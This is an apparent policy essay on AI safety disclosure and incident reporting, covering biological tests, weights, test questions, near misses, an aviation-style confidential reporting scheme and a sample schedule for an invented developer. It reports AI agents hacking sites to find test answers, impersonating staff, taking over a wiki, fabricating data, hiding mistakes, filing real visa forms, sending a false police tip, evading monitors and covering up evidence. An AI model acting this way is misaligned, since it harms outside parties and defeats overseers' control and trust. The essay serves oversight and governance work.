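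These two exceptions are easy to confuse, as *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) shows in its review of what companies could disclose before they train a model. The biggest data centres are increasingly obvious, and satellites can see the gas turbines beside them, which weakens any claim a company might make that naming its site would invite attack. Companies also call their training data commercially sensitive, which it often is, though critics allege that some want to hide copyrighted material from people who might sue. A useful way to check a claim of hazard is to ask whether the company would withhold the same detail if the result were flattering.

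### Biological and cyber tests

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and a detailed account of the test might also help someone do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among AI developers, distinguishes information hazards (facts that someone could misuse) from attention hazards (the risk that a report alerts people to a threat they had not thought of).

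The forum sorts test information into three tiers. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Governments, trusted researchers and other developers would also get full threat models and detailed methods. Only those who need to act on a problem would learn exactly how to defeat a particular model's safeguards.

The forum argues from possible harms and gives no case in which a published test helped an attacker. That is thin evidence, though it may justify some caution when the possible harm is a pandemic. The forum also bases its tiers partly on commercial reasons. It would restrict custom-made benchmarks partly because they are proprietary, and it cites "proprietary concerns" as well as misuse for keeping training data private.

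Some experts want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model turns out to have the ability, the forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each choice is defensible, but together they would give the public better evidence about safe models than about dangerous ones.

Even reassuring results can be hard to judge. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who examined OpenAI's biological tests of o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for laboratory skill, and outsiders could see this weakness only because OpenAI had described the tests.

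In software security, researchers who find an unknown flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish later, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* suggests treating dangerous AI capabilities similarly. The forum would let details of a model's vulnerability circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This suits software, where a fix removes most of the danger. But a method for making a biological virus more harmful stays dangerous after the developer has corrected its model, so some biological details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

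### Model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot take the weights back. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The demonstration doesn't show how often criminals would do the same. But the models ran on local machines, so no AI company could have stopped the worm by closing an account.

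Weights are also a company's most valuable property, so it would guard them even if they were harmless. The safety argument for secrecy is weak for an old model that is less capable than those anyone can already download. It also doesn't justify silence about security. Belfield suggests that a company tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which of five standard security levels it has reached and how.

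### Test questions

If the questions and answers from a safety test appear online, a later model may learn them during training and score well without having the ability the test measures. This would make the test less useful and could mislead anyone who relies on the score.

AI agents may also go looking for answers. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for benchmark answers that did not exist, tried to break into its database, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they realised it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. OpenAI's agents had also been looking for test answers when they hacked Hugging Face. These cases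 are good evidence for protecting answers, but they don't measure how much published questions distort later scores.

A company could use the same argument to hide a bad test. It can avoid suspicion of this by publishing a sample question, letting an outside assessor read the rest, and releasing all the questions when it retires the test.

### Users' conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and removing their names before publication may not be enough to conceal who they are. If the only vet in a village asks how to dismiss her assistant, the assistant may recognise her from the published conversation. Users bear this risk, so a company should not accept it on their behalf.

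But privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI already uses AI models, which it calls judges, to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse and to assess whether ChatGPT was at fault. The results are then grouped into themes. A company could publish how often each theme occurs without revealing anyone's words. A company that refuses is probably worried about its reputation.

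### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Voluntary US guidance issued in October 2026 is more specific, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, does something significant that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident.

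For example, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Across runs in May and August 2026, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Publishing this account gives an attacker almost no useful information.

Companies have nevertheless been slow to disclose more serious events. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A victim's need for time to close a security hole may justify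 delaying public disclosure, but it is also a reason to tell the victim quickly.

Outsiders sometimes reveal AI incidents before the company does. In September 2026 researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that OpenAI's agents had taken over. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Less than two weeks later it published a reporting framework and six more incidents, including some in which agents made up data and hid their mistakes (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). Publicity evidently prompted some openness, but OpenAI still chose which incidents to reveal.

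### Why a company might stop looking

A candid incident report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A company may therefore prefer not to look for bad results if it must publish all of them.

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw. Finding and fixing it would cost the company $5 million, and publishing the finding would cost another $30 million in lost sales and legal bills. If the company never looks, an outsider has a one in four chance of discovering the flaw, and that discovery would cost the company $60 million. Not looking therefore costs $15 million on average. The company will look if it can report the flaw in confidence, which would cost only $5 million, but not if it has to publish, which would cost $35 million. If outsiders had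 a three in four chance of finding the flaw, not looking would cost $45 million on average, and the company would look even if it had to publish.

Companies have more reason to look for problems in their models if they can report what they find confidentially and if outsiders will test the models too. Governments could also make it easier to see when tests haven't been done. Belfield wants companies to announce, before training a model, who will test it, with what resources and for how many weeks, so that people can later check whether the companies kept their word. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal protection for what companies report. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests a deposit that companies would gradually get back if they took part in good faith.

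It is hard to know how strong the incentive not to look is in practice, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results.

### What pilots can tell NASA

American aviation has had an answer to this problem since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, gives up some of its power to punish people in exchange for learning about their mistakes. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules.

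Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. She has ten days to send a report to NASA, which has no power over her licence. NASA time-stamps the strip of the form that carries her name, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that might identify her and uses such reports in its published findings. If the FAA hears about the mistake from another source, it can still find that she broke the rules, but her receipt protects her from a fine or suspension.

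The protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot also loses it if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

The FAA says that NASA has never breached the scheme's confidentiality. The scheme's effect on safety is harder to determine. Commercial aviation has become much safer over several decades, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) attributes much of the progress to shared incident databases. But the databases it describes contain detailed public investigations by specialists as well as confidential reports, and aircraft and training also improved.

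*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. Copying it for AI would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but people in the AI industry might easily guess which company's system a report was about.

Whoever designs a scheme for AI would also have to decide whom to protect. An engineer who reports a mistake is in much the same position as the pilot, but a company may have deliberately chosen to run agents with weak monitoring. The aviation scheme excludes accidents, and the Hugging Face hack would probably count as one, so confidential reports would not remove the need for investigators.

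*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation works partly because airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate. If one body plays several of these roles, companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicise them. The October guidance lets AI companies report to three federal agencies, which deal with technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, but none exists to investigate AI accidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, combined with trials of legal protection for companies that report early.

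According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

### More logs than anyone can read

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents and each writes 50,000 words of logs a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words a day, so reading everything would take more than 4,000 people. AI systems will have to do most of the reading, whoever is allowed to see the logs.

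There is little public evidence about how much such systems miss. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem. Tracking mood helps narrow the search, but it could miss deception, because the mood of a user whom the model has deceived may not get worse.

METR tested the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and found new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later found new weaknesses in a test at OpenAI. These tests show that a capable agent might evade the monitors, but not how often ordinary misconduct goes unnoticed. In one case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September.

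The problem is worse when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million agent sessions contain serious misconduct, and an AI reader catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so people must check more than 100 sessions for each real case. It will also miss ten cases, which may be the best hidden.

An outside assessor could measure this by planting known cases of misconduct in the logs and publishing the share that the AI reader found. The test would be more convincing if it included AI readers from several companies, since one developer's models might all miss the same cases. It would also require complete logs. METR warns that agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and the federal guidance asks companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

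Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise information for auditors when it is too sensitive to share directly. But an auditor who can't read the original has little way of knowing what the summary left out.

### One release, item by item

In June 2025, METR published a note on what companies should share about the risks of their models. METR called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should see because of its experience with the *Frontier Risk Report*. A schedule agreed in advance could set these standards.

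The table shows a possible schedule for an invented company, Fernhill, which starts training a model in January and releases it in September. The schedule assumes a regulator with the power to order publication and an independent body that receives near-miss reports, as NASA does.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Outside assessor | Other developers | Who may overrule a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
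| Test plan | Before training: who will test, and for how long | Same day, with expected computing power and abilities | Same day, with budgets | Same as public | Regulator |
| Biological tests | At release: general method, main results, limitations | All results, when staff first use the model | All results, as testing proceeds | Detailed methods at release, through a trusted network | Regulator, advised by biosecurity officials |
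| Ways round safeguards | After a fix, or after 12 months | Within three days of discovery | Within three days | Within three days if their models may share the flaw | Regulator |
| Weights | Never; at release, whether security meets the company's policy | Security level and measures, before training | Runs the model on Fernhill's computers before release | Never | Nobody for weights; regulator for the security statement |
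| Test questions | One sample at release; the rest when the test is retired | On request | All, before testing | When the test is retired, or earlier by agreement | Regulator |
| Users' conversations | Totals by type of problem, every three months | Individual records only with a court order | Anonymised samples from users who agreed, every three months | Same as public | A court |
| Near misses | Anonymised summary within three months | Anonymised report within 30 days | Full logs, on request | Cause and remedy within 30 days | Independent reporting body |
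| Safety committee's discussion | Reasons at release; full transcript after five years, as at the Federal Reserve | Transcript within a week | Transcript within a week | Same as public | Regulator |

During a test in June, one of Fernhill's agents tries to order from a real supplier, and a filter blocks the order. The engineer in charge reports this to the independent body within ten days and receives a receipt. By July other developers know what went wrong and which kind of filter worked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also calls for timely warnings to those who can act on them.

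Fernhill's staff start using the model for their own work in July, so the regulator and the assessor get a risk report two months before the public does. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* recommends such a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

In September Fernhill publishes its biological results with two passages blacked out. One names a virus, and the other says that the study had only twelve participants. The assessor, who has read both, says publicly that the first redaction is justified and the second is not. The regulator agrees and orders Fernhill to publish the number, because revealing a small sample may be embarrassing but would not help anyone make a weapon. Fernhill can appeal to a judge, who reads the passage in private. The passage stays hidden until the judge rules, since a court cannot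 undo a publication. Any member of the public could also ask for a review, much as a Swede can when a municipality refuses to release a document.

### Who would object

Fernhill would object to announcing its test plan before training, because rivals could estimate when it planned to release the model. It might also complain about the paperwork. Belfield replies that a company already has this kind of information, and that writing it up costs little compared with training the model. But Fernhill would probably worry most about the regulator's power to overrule redactions, since officials could misjudge what a competitor might learn from a passage.

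The deadlines would also draw criticism. *Attaching requirements to model releases* predicts that companies will press safety staff to rush work that is due at release, and suggests allowing a delay before publication. Fernhill could publish a summary in September and the details two months later, though people would already be using the model before the details came out. The paper also argues against tying transparency requirements to internal use, at least until AI progress speeds up rapidly.

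Security officials might think that even a short summary of the biological tests attracts too much attention. Victims of AI accidents would worry instead that confidential reports could hide evidence they need in court. The aviation rules partly address this worry because they exclude accidents and let the FAA act on what it learns elsewhere. But someone harmed in a later accident might want to know whether the company had reported a similar near miss.

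Advocates of full openness would say that the schedule leaves most of the evidence with a few assessors and officials, who may overlook a danger an outsider would have spotted. They could point to METR's experience, where secrecy kept useful colleagues out of the discussion. They might also doubt that the regulator would use its powers against a company the government depended on. The United States does not yet have such a regulator, and the FDA's trouble finding staff to redact its letters suggests that a new one could easily fall behind.
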